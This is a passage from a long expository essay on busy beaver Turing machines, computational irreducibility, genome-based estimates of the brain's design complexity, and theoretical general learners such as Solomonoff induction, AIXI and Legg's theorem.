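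Blanchard and colleagues present their own forecast, partly as a joke, as the continuation of a long tradition. This time, though, researchers can point to particular six-state machines that they don't expect anyone to solve. If the six-state machines were just more numerous and more tedious than the five-state ones, the record of earlier forecasts would be a good reason to ignore this one.

### Antihydra

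The best known of these is Antihydra. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, mxdys reported its strange behaviour in June 2024, and a contributor called Racheline soon worked out what it was computing. In effect, the machine starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down when the result is not a whole number:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, 1,021, 1,531, 2,296, …

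A score starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd number. Antihydra halts if and only if the score ever drops below zero. Nine of the fifteen numbers above are even and six are odd, so the score is now 12.

It almost certainly never drops below zero. Suppose that even and odd numbers turned up like heads and tails. The score would then rise by half a point per number on average. Let q be the chance that it ever falls to one below its present value. Half the time it does so immediately. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so

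q = 1/2 + q³/2.

The solution below 1 is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The chance that the score ever falls by k points is qᵏ. For the machine to halt, the score would have to fall by more than a billion points from where long simulations have left it. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of this at about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵.

This is not a proof, because the sequence is not random. Researchers have proved that some other machines never halt, even though a poor probabilistic model gave them a 100 per cent chance of halting. To settle whether Antihydra halts, someone would have to prove something about the order of even and odd numbers throughout an endless sequence.

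Mathematicians have been stuck on a similar problem since the 1930s. The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. As with Antihydra, each step depends on whether the last number was even or odd, and nobody can prove how that pattern behaves in the long run. A proof of the Collatz conjecture would not automatically settle Antihydra, but the resemblance is the main reason researchers expect Antihydra to be hard. Brubaker explains in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that researchers don't expect to find the sixth busy beaver number soon because they would have to understand Antihydra first.

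Proving a value for S(6) would require settling whether Antihydra halts, just as proving a value for S(25) would require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

We can state what Antihydra computes in two sentences, but we can't prove whether it halts. We didn't need to describe what Machlin and Stout's four-state machine computes to prove that it never halts. Even for a machine with only a dozen table entries, we can therefore have an explanation without a prediction, or the reverse.

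Other six-state machines lead to equally simple questions. One machine starts with the pair (a, b) = (1, 2). At each step, it replaces the pair with (a − b, 4b + 2) if a is at least b, and with (2a + 1, b − a) otherwise. The pairs begin (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18), and the machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal. Nobody has proved whether that happens. Researchers don't have a confident guess about another machine, which they estimate has a two in five chance of halting.

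### Six-state machines in 2026

The six-state tree contains about 33 billion machines. Volunteers share lists of the ones that nobody has decided, called holdouts, and BusyBeaverWiki collects these lists without independently verifying them.

| Date | Six-state holdouts |
|---|---|
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 |
| 8 November 2024 | 4,408 |
| 30 December 2025 | 1,326 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
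| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

The recent lists count a group of machines as one if settling any of them would settle the rest. Without this grouping, the latest count is 1,303 unsettled machines, according to BusyBeaverWiki, or about four in every hundred million.

The total fell by 327 in the first eight months of 2026 and by 391 in the next two. A draft of the September newsletter on BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of that month's increase to AI solvers, but doesn't give the number of machines they solved. In the cases the wiki describes, humans still chose the targets and checked the results, so the totals alone don't show how much of the work AI systems did.

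Proof assistants have checked several results that people obtained with AI. In July, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the five-state proof from Coq into Lean, except for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, and BusyBeaverWiki records that the translation was complete by 25 July. This added a second check of a known theorem. In August, a contributor called carrino used Claude to finish a Coq proof of a new result, for a variant of the problem that asks how long a four-state machine can run before it permanently stops using at least one of its states. The answer is 32,779,478 steps.

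In September a contributor called prurq reported that GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, had solved 21 of the 60 machines with two states and five symbols that were still undecided. By 9 October there were 22 such proofs in Lean, but BusyBeaverWiki still marked them as unofficial. On 3 November mxdys confirmed all 22 in Rocq, leaving 37 machines undecided.

In August, mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 six-state holdouts. When BusyBeaverWiki reported the proofs, two had been checked and 18 were still under review. Sixteen of those 18 were for machines in a single family, which mxdys had solved by 4 September. Nobody has solved the six-state machine Antihydra.

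### Computational irreducibility

Whether a machine ever halts is a question about its entire future. We can also ask a narrower question, such as what the tape will look like after a million steps. We can always find out by running the machine, but we would like a faster way. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much work as running it. He proposed the idea in the 1980s, and in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he argued that it applies to most systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple.

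Some systems have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, which works on a row of cells like Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. Checking those two cells replaces more than a million cell updates.

No shortcut for predicting Rule 110 can work well for every starting row. Rule 110 is universal, so such a shortcut would speed up every program translated into a row, and theorists have proved that some computations need at least a certain amount of time on any computer. But this doesn't show how hard it is to predict Rule 110 from one particular row.

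A busy beaver machine's run can look hopelessly complicated and still have a short description, which gives us reason to be careful about calling a process irreducible because it looks complicated. The 47 million steps of the five-state winner can be summarised by a sequence of fifteen numbers. We know that Skelet #1 runs for more than 10⁵¹ steps only because someone found a shortcut, and the same is true of what we know about the six-state record holder, whose running time is too large to write in ordinary notation. These machines are not a fair sample, though, since the ones without a known shortcut are still on the list of holdouts.

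Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, asked whether we could predict a summary of an irreducible process instead of every detail. They divided a row of cells into blocks of N cells and used a function P to replace each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a simpler rule g that predicts the summary correctly:

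P(fᴺ(x)) = g(P(x)).

Here x is the starting row and fᴺ means running the original rule f for N steps. The equation means that we get the same result whether we run the original system for N steps and then summarise it, or summarise it first and then run the simpler rule for one step. Physicists call this coarse-graining.

Rule 146 is an example we can check by hand. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise it becomes 0. We divide the row into blocks of three and summarise each block as 1 if it is 111 and 0 otherwise. Three new 1s in a row can come only from five old 1s in a row, because neighbouring triples overlap and a triple of 100 or 001 soon forces a 0 next to it. A block of 111 must therefore have come from nine 1s three steps earlier, filling that block and both its neighbours. So a summary cell stays 1 only if it and its neighbours are all 1, which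 is Rule 128, one of the simplest rules. Under Rule 128, every stretch of 1s shrinks until nothing is left.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including Rule 110. An irreducible system can therefore still have some features that are easy to predict.

A coarse-graining is useful only if it keeps the features we care about, and satisfying the equation doesn't guarantee that. The summary of Rule 146 correctly predicts that full blocks will disappear from a typical random row, but it doesn't describe the intricate pattern that remains. For Rule 110 we can make an even less informative summary. The pattern 01010 can never appear after the first step, because no earlier row leads to it. If we mark each block of five cells as 1 when it reads 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every mark is 0 from then on. This summary satisfies the equation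 perfectly but predicts almost nothing anyone would want to know.

### Neural networks as bounded computations

One pass through a neural network always ends, because the network has a fixed number of layers and we know in advance how many multiplications and additions it will take. We can find any single output by running the network, so undecidability does not directly apply to a single pass. A chatbot makes one pass for each word or piece of a word that it writes, and its developers can limit how many it writes. In theory, the halting problem arises only if we let a model run indefinitely with unlimited memory to read from and write to.

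But a decidable question can still take far too long to answer by brute force. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long, so nobody can check that the model behaves well by trying them all. As with the four-state machine, we would need a proof that covers many cases at once. Computer scientists do this for some small networks with abstract interpretation, a general technique that includes Closed Tape Language. They calculate a set that must contain every output for a range of inputs, then check that the set contains nothing dangerous.

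Searching for the shortest account of a network takes a lot of computation for a similar reason. If we set a limit on running time, we could in theory test every program shorter than a given length against the network. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of just 300 bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Theorists have proved that some versions of the search for small circuits inside networks are also intractable. Researchers have classified every Turing machine with a 44-bit table, but have not managed to do the same for 56-bit tables. Anyone looking for a short account of a network with billions of weights has to decide in advance what sort of account to look for, much as the volunteers who write deciders choose which kinds of loops and closed sets to try.

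## Does the brain show that intelligence has a short design?

A genome of about three billion letters is enough to grow a human brain with some 100 trillion connections. Several people have concluded from this that the design of an intelligent system can be much shorter than the finished system. They are probably right, but the design could still be several hundred megabytes long, which could be far too much for anyone to understand. The genome is also only part of the description, because a cell has to read it and the brain needs a world to learn from.

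### Nielsen's estimate

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen compares the length of a list of the brain's connections with the length of the genetic instructions for growing them. DNA is a string of base pairs, each of which is one of four chemical letters. His calculation goes as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of their roughly 3 billion base pairs.
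2. It takes two bits to pick one of four letters, so the difference comes to 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of the difference affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, for the sake of argument, which leaves 125 million bits.
4. English text carries about one bit per letter. The same amount of information would fill 25 million words, or about thirty King James Bibles.
5. Ten numbers for each of the 100 trillion connections would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ bits.

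The genetic description is therefore about half a billion times shorter than the list of connections.

The second step is too low because two bits specify the letter but not its position in the genome. If the differences were scattered at random, specifying their 125 million positions would take another 750 million bits. Real differences often come in long blocks, which take fewer bits to locate, so the correct figure is somewhere in between. The fifth step is on the high side. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, allows 37 bits per connection, enough to identify one target among 100 billion neurons. This gives 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about one-nineteenth of Nielsen's figure, though it leaves out the strength of each connection.

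A more serious problem is that the 125 million bits are enough to describe a human brain only if we already have the design of a chimpanzee's. The figure is an estimate of K(human | chimpanzee), in the notation for Kolmogorov complexity, and it omits everything the two brains share. Nielsen admits this and guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the difference. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If Zador is right, most of what we want to know is in the shared design that Nielsen's estimate leaves out.

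We can avoid the dispute by counting the whole genome, which requires no guess about which letters matter. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit at 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. That is 48 times Nielsen's figure but about 600,000 times smaller than Zador's figure for the wiring. Nielsen's main conclusion still holds. The genome is too small to contain a list of the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for producing them.

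### Kurzweil and Myers

In August 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil got into a public argument over a similar calculation. According to a press report of his talk, he compressed the genome's 800 million bytes to 50 million by removing repetition. He assigned half of that to the brain, which gave 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The compressed figure is somewhat uncertain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil gives 23 million bytes for the useful information in the whole genome.

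The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the design of the brain is not in the genome at all, which he called "the data" rather than "the program." In his view, the genome holds molecular tools, along with switches that make cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain forms through interactions between cells as the body develops. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists had to find out what it does by experiment, because its effects depend on other proteins.

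Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had claimed that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers rejected this claim too. He argued that a process can start with little information and gain more through many later interactions, so the initial amount doesn't limit the result. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor to estimate how much information it takes to create Microsoft Word.

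By Kolmogorov's measure, Kurzweil is right about any process that runs without outside input or chance. The output can be more complex than the program by at most a constant, however many steps the program takes, as with the five-state busy beaver. But if we measure complexity by how many interactions someone would have to trace, a short program sets no useful limit, and Myers's point about RHEB is a good one. His processor example is weaker because the software comes from outside the processor, so it's a fair comparison for what a brain learns but a poor one for what grows from the genome.

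Development also needs input from outside the genome, and the first source is the cell. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins. The genome includes instructions for most of this machinery, but only a working cell can follow them, much as a Python script needs an interpreter. Physical forces also contribute, for example by folding each chain of amino acids into its shape. A computer simulation that grew a brain would have to include both the cell's machinery and the physics, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

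This is a good reason not to treat 750 megabytes as the length of a complete design, but a much weaker reason to doubt the comparison with the brain's wiring. The machinery that reads the human genome is closely related to the machinery that reads a mouse's, so it probably holds little information specific to human brains. To contain a full list of the brain's connections, the egg would need hundreds of thousands of times as much information about the brain as its DNA can hold, and Myers doesn't suggest where that information might be.

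The brain's development also depends on its environment. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post, objects that no brain exists before interaction with an environment. The visual cortex needs light to develop properly, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. The post concludes that Kurzweil overestimates how tightly the genome limits the brain. For an adult brain this is clearly correct. However, children grow up intelligent in very different homes and countries, so the environment may provide experience without providing any special instructions for building a learner. In the same way, an AI system learns from its data, but the training script specifies how it learns.

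The two men also disagreed about repetition in the brain. Kurzweil pointed out that the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers answered that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is unique, that the differences matter, and that the genome doesn't specify them. If Myers is right, the differences must come from experience or chance. We would need to know them to copy a particular brain, such as Kurzweil's, but perhaps not to build another brain of the same general kind.

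None of these arguments shows that people could understand the design. Nielsen hopes a group of specialists could collectively grasp 125 million bits, because that is an amount of information on a human scale. One person could read 25 million words in a year, since it would take about 1,700 hours at 250 words a minute. But people write English to be understood, and nothing similar shaped DNA. Even a rule table as small as Skelet #17's can be very hard to understand.

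### The rewired ferrets

Since the genome can't list the connections of the cortex, using a single learning procedure throughout the cortex would be an economical way to set them. Nielsen's main evidence for such a procedure is an experiment on ferrets.

In a normal ferret, signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex through one relay station, and signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through another. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) cut off the normal input to the auditory relay in newborn ferrets but left its connections with the cortex intact. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

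Cells in a normal visual cortex each respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles. Around certain points, called pinwheels, the preferred angles are arranged like spokes. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones, imaged cortical activity, and recorded from single cells.

The rewired auditory cortex had developed a map of angles, and its cells were as selective as those in a normal visual cortex. But the map was less orderly. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex, and its patches of similar cells were larger. The long-range connections within the rewired area were patchier than in a normal auditory cortex but less regular than in a visual one. In the auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets, the same imaging method detected no response to the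 patterns.

A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use these signals. After surgeons destroyed the normal visual pathway, rewired ferrets could still respond to a light as a light rather than a sound. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. When surgeons destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets no longer responded to the light as a light.

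In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that this does not show that the auditory cortex took on a new function. Telling a light from a sound doesn't require a map of angles, so the area may just have applied a general operation, signal detection, to an unusual input. They think genetics fixes the basic organisation of the cortex and that no region can take on just any role, even early in life.

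Their interpretation rules out the idea that any part of the cortex can learn to do anything. It is compatible with a common procedure, and may even support one, because it implies that the auditory and visual areas were already performing similar operations. The experiment doesn't show how much of this is learning. *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex* presents a model in which the map of angles follows from the geometry of the incoming fibres, so any piece of cortex with the same pattern of fibres would have a similar map. Even if the two areas share a learning procedure, the experiment compared only early stages of two senses, so it provides no evidence about whether planning or language works the same way.

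### Minsky's society and innate behaviour

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought the search for a single principle was a mistake. In his Society of Mind theory, intelligence comes from many simple processes, or agents, that differ greatly from one another. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Minsky wrote, "The trick is that there is no trick." He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of them involved in different mental activities.

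Nielsen replies that common principles could have produced these differences, just as gravity accounts for the motions of both comets and planets. The analogy shows that a simple explanation is possible but gives no reason to think it likely. Artificial networks provide a better argument, since training with one rule can produce both edge detectors and face detectors. We would therefore expect specialised parts in an adult brain whether it has many separate designs or one learning procedure that receives different inputs in different places.

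The same problem affects the evidence from human universals. Nielsen mentions that all cultures have music, swear words and verbs, which some researchers take as a sign of specialised machinery in the brain. People everywhere also have similar bodies and face similar problems, so different cultures could have learned some of these things separately.

Behaviour that appears before an animal has had a chance to learn is harder to explain away, and Zador gives several examples. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine without any training. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs burrows like those of its biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things when they first see one.

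Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. The human brain has a region, the fusiform face area, that responds specially to faces, and damage to it can permanently impair face recognition. Zador suggests that the circuitry is innate but that each person has to learn which faces to recognise. Similarly, rats have an innate tendency to map their surroundings. Young rats form a map the first time they leave the nest, and its contents depend on the place.

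### The genomic bottleneck

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that evolution has had to squeeze it through a "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* avoids this bottleneck because its genome could hold about 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection between its 302 neurons has only about 91,000 entries. A mammal's genome, by contrast, has room only for rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours".

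A short rule can have a very complicated result. Zador's example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. He also describes evolution as an outer loop of learning, in which quadrillions of animals lived and died over hundreds of millions of years. The genome therefore contains knowledge as well as a method for acquiring more. This makes the genome a poor match for the design of a language model, which starts without inherited knowledge and gets almost everything from data. Because the genome includes this knowledge, the learning rules alone could be much shorter than its 750 megabytes.

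In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether useful networks can pass through such a bottleneck. They gave every neuron in a large network a label of binary digits. A second, much smaller network, which stands in for the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network.

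The researchers briefly trained the large network on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the small network's imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point and repeated the process, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits. They measured success by how well the large network performed with the generated weights and no further training.

| Task | Weights and other parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score after ordinary training |
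|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on all three. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to that level, so the small network had captured more than the right mix of large and small weights. On the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one.

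The results for learning were more mixed. A network that started with weights compressed from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. On the photographs, compression gave the network a better starting score but did not make it learn faster. The generated weights did help with one new task, reading house numbers, where they worked as well as the original weights despite the 92-fold compression. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the original.

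Similar methods seem to work elsewhere. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the small network gives a range of likely values for each weight, and the exact value is picked at random. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks with feedback loops performed equally well on two tasks whether their weights were trained directly or produced by a small generator, but the generated weights were much more compressible. Its discussion suggests that a network's size and complexity may depend only partly on how difficult its task is.

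These experiments show that a far shorter description can produce a working substitute for a trained network with hundreds of thousands of weights. Their compression ratios are well below the roughly 600,000-fold compression that the genome would need for the brain's wiring. Larger networks might allow higher ratios, because the labels that identify neurons lengthen slowly as a network grows, and 37 binary digits are enough to distinguish 100 billion neurons. But being able to label every neuron doesn't guarantee that a small generator can find good weights. The ratios also leave out the code that runs the generator and the architecture of the large network, which the researchers chose.

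A generator with 1,973 parameters is still a neural network, and nobody has turned it into a set of rules that a person could follow. But the filters in the compressed digit network resembled general detectors of edges and stripes, while those in the ordinary network looked more like particular digits. This may make the compressed network somewhat easier to interpret, though the researchers did not test that.

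### Learning rules and innate rewards

If the genome contains both learning rules and inherited knowledge, the learning rules might be simple while most of the complexity lies elsewhere. Some of it might be in the reward system, which determines what an animal finds pleasant, painful or worth attending to. An animal may need separate innate detectors to recognize food, danger, mates and offspring. Some detectors would be useful only to certain species, such as one that makes rats avoid fox urine.

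The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a similar division. He argues that the cortex and several other large regions begin with no useful knowledge and learn by general procedures, while circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem provide the innate drives that steer the learning. In 2025 he argued that the cortex is evidence for a fairly simple core algorithm that AI researchers have yet to discover.

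Newborn monkeys' preference for faces fits this view, because a crude innate detector could draw their attention to faces and a general procedure in the cortex could then learn to tell them apart. But the preference also fits Zador's suggestion that the face area has specialised circuitry from the beginning. Makin and Krakauer claim that genetics largely fixes the organisation of the cortex. That is harder to reconcile with a cortex that starts with no useful knowledge, unless genetics fixes only which inputs each region receives and how its parts connect.

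An experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues shows why a reward might need a longer description than expected. They trained a simulated two-legged cheetah to move forward as fast as possible. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs, and these could earn about as much reward as the ones that ran. An engineer could add a penalty for each of these behaviors to get normal running, but that would make the reward longer. With the network's weights compressed 4.9 times, however, the cheetahs ran normally with the same reward. So some behavior that seems to require a more detailed reward may come from limits on the network instead.

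Nobody has measured how the information in the genome is split between learning rules, rewards and innate wiring. Lillicrap and Kording note that most of our roughly 20,000 genes probably don't carry information about the brain, but that we don't know how much non-coding DNA contributes. What we know about the genome is therefore compatible with either a short learning rule or a long one.

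## Can a short program be a powerful general learner?

We can't tell from the genome how short a learning rule can be. Theorists have defined ideal general learners in one line, but no computer can run them. Computable versions can also be short, though they would take far longer to run than the universe has existed. In 2006 Shane Legg proved that any computable predictor guaranteed to learn a sufficiently wide range of sequences must be complex. His theorem still allows short programs to learn well.

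### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next bit of any sequence of 0s and 1s. We consider every program that could be printing the sequence, discard those that disagree with the bits so far, and let the rest vote. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its vote. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the total weight of the programs that fit a string x as

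ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all p with U(p) = x*,

where U is a universal Turing machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and x* means any output that begins with x. The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of another program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three programs matter:

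| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 16/512 | 01010101… |
| Print 0101, then only 1s | 8 bits | 2/512 | 01011111… |
| Print 010101, then only 1s | 9 bits | 1/512 | 01010111… |

After 0101, all three programs still fit. The first and third predict a 0, so its probability is 17/19, or 89 per cent. If the next two bits are 0 and 1, the second program no longer fits, and the probability of a 0 coming next rises to 16/17, or 94 per cent.

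The method can make only a limited number of bad predictions. Suppose the shortest program for an endless sequence has K bits. This program always fits, so ξ never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. But ξ falls by at least half whenever the method gives the bit that comes next a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most K times. A program for the binary digits of pi needs fewer than 2,000 bits, so the method would make fewer than 2,000 bad predictions over the entire sequence. Hutter considers sequence prediction solved, apart from the computation required.

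This guarantee requires giving every possible program some weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates why with someone who starts by treating every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. Because there are infinitely many proportions, "exactly 100 per cent" has probability zero, and it stays at zero even after a million black ravens. If the same person had given half the initial probability to "all ravens are black", the probability of that hypothesis would have risen to 101/102, or about 99 per cent, after 100 black ravens.

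Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the guarantee doesn't depend on favouring short programs. If some other rule gave the true program a weight of w, the same argument would allow at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

The weights also depend on the programming language. If another language swapped the lengths of the first and third programs in the table, the probability that a 1 follows 010101 would be 94 per cent. Both languages limit the number of mistakes, but they can still lead to completely different predictions for the next bit.

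Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because we would have to solve the halting problem to know which programs belong in the sum. A program that hasn't printed x yet may still print it later. If we run more programs for longer, our estimate of ξ(x) can only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such sums, and the next program we find may raise or lower that ratio. Sterkenburg notes that we therefore can't be sure a later estimate of the prediction is better than an earlier one.

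### AIXI

An agent also has to choose actions, which affect what it sees next. Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's method to this case. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The programs in the sum now play the part of the environment, taking the agent's actions as input and returning observations and rewards. AIXI looks for the policy p, or plan for responding to whatever happens, that maximises

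Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), summed over all environments q that fit the history so far,

where V(p, q) is the total future reward, up to some final cycle, from following p in environment q. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, sees what happens and calculates again.

Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and it has one button press left. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left button gives nothing and the right gives 10. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 2 for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, although it will probably get nothing.

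Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he only expects it to be universally optimal and doesn't present this as a theorem. He says no agent can have a guarantee like the one for prediction, because actions can have permanent consequences. For example, a robot may work perfectly until its battery runs flat, and then it's too late to learn about recharging. Hutter concludes that a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive, as many newborn animals do.

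According to Hutter, many AI researchers believe that intelligence can't be condensed into a few formulas. He disagrees in theory, because AIXI is only a few formulas. In practice, he agrees that an AI system should have special-purpose methods from the start, to reduce computation.

### The running time of computable versions

Levin search is a computable method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each ℓ-bit program a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks every answer (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). If an ℓ-bit program can find and check the answer in t steps, Levin search needs at most 2^ℓ · t steps.

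This makes Levin search optimal up to a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but the factor can be enormous. If the best program is 20 bits long and runs in one second, the search could take 12 days. If it is 100 bits long, about the length of twelve typed characters, the search could take roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

Hutter found an algorithm that reduces this factor to 5 and works for any well-defined problem. It spends 10 per cent of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, 10 per cent calculating these time limits, and 80 per cent running the program that currently has the lowest limit. If t(x) is the proven time limit of some program on input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

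5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

steps. The constants d and c don't depend on x, but c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's estimate of c is more than 10³⁰². *The New AI* warns that both large factors and large added constants may make universal search infeasible in practice.

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, uses only programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per cycle. It first checks every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their future reward. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest reward estimate. AIXItl's code can be very short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits on program length, running time and proof length. But each cycle may take about 2ˡ · t steps. If l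 is 1,000, that could mean running 10³⁰¹ programs before every action, and the initial proof check would usually take even longer.

These methods are general because they try everything. A practical learner has to skip nearly all of that search, so it needs some assumption about where the good answers are.

### Legg's theorem

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short computable predictor can learn every sequence that a program can print, even with unlimited time, memory and data. His predictors are programs that take any finite string of bits and always return a guess about the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on.

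For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence that it never gets right. We ask the predictor for its first guess and write down the opposite. Then we show it that bit, ask for the next guess, write down the opposite again, and continue forever. Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
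| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor gets every bit of 101010… wrong. A predictor that repeats the bit from two places earlier, guessing 0 for the first two bits, would learn this sequence, but the same construction would then give 11001100…, and the new predictor would get every bit of that wrong. Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument, called diagonalisation, in 1963 to criticise Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. The argument also works for predictors that give probabilities, because we can always choose a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

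The contrary sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. To print it, we need only the predictor and a few fixed instructions that run it and reverse each guess. If these instructions take c bits, then

K(contrary sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c.

Suppose a predictor learns every sequence whose complexity is at most n. It can't learn its contrary sequence, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. The predictor's complexity must therefore be greater than n − c.

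Legg also constructed a predictor that comes close to this limit, with a complexity of about n plus a small multiple of log n. Nearly all of its length is taken up by one large number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print endless sequences. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough, then follows the first one that agrees with the data. The predictor uses h only to decide when to stop waiting for the other programs, and gets no information from it about which patterns are common in the world. Working out h for a large n would be as hopeless as finding a large busy beaver number.

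Solomonoff's method is exempt from the theorem only because it isn't computable, so no program can print its contrary sequence. Sterkenburg points out that any computable approximation loses the guarantee that it will learn every computable sequence.

### How much Legg's theorem rules out

The theorem allows quite short programs to be capable learners. At thirty characters a line, a 3,000-line program takes 720,000 bits. Even if we could compress it to a tenth of that length, Legg's bound would allow it to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to roughly 72,000 bits. A particular 3,000-line program may still be unable to do so, but its length would not be the reason.

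Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all sufficiently large n. This includes sequences within that limit that were designed to defeat the predictor. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one whose output matches the bits seen so far to predict the next bit. Eventually, all its predictions are correct. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore extremely slow to compute. No program for one of them can stay under the limit of 2ⁿ steps forever, and for the first 100 bits that limit is already more than 10³⁰ steps.

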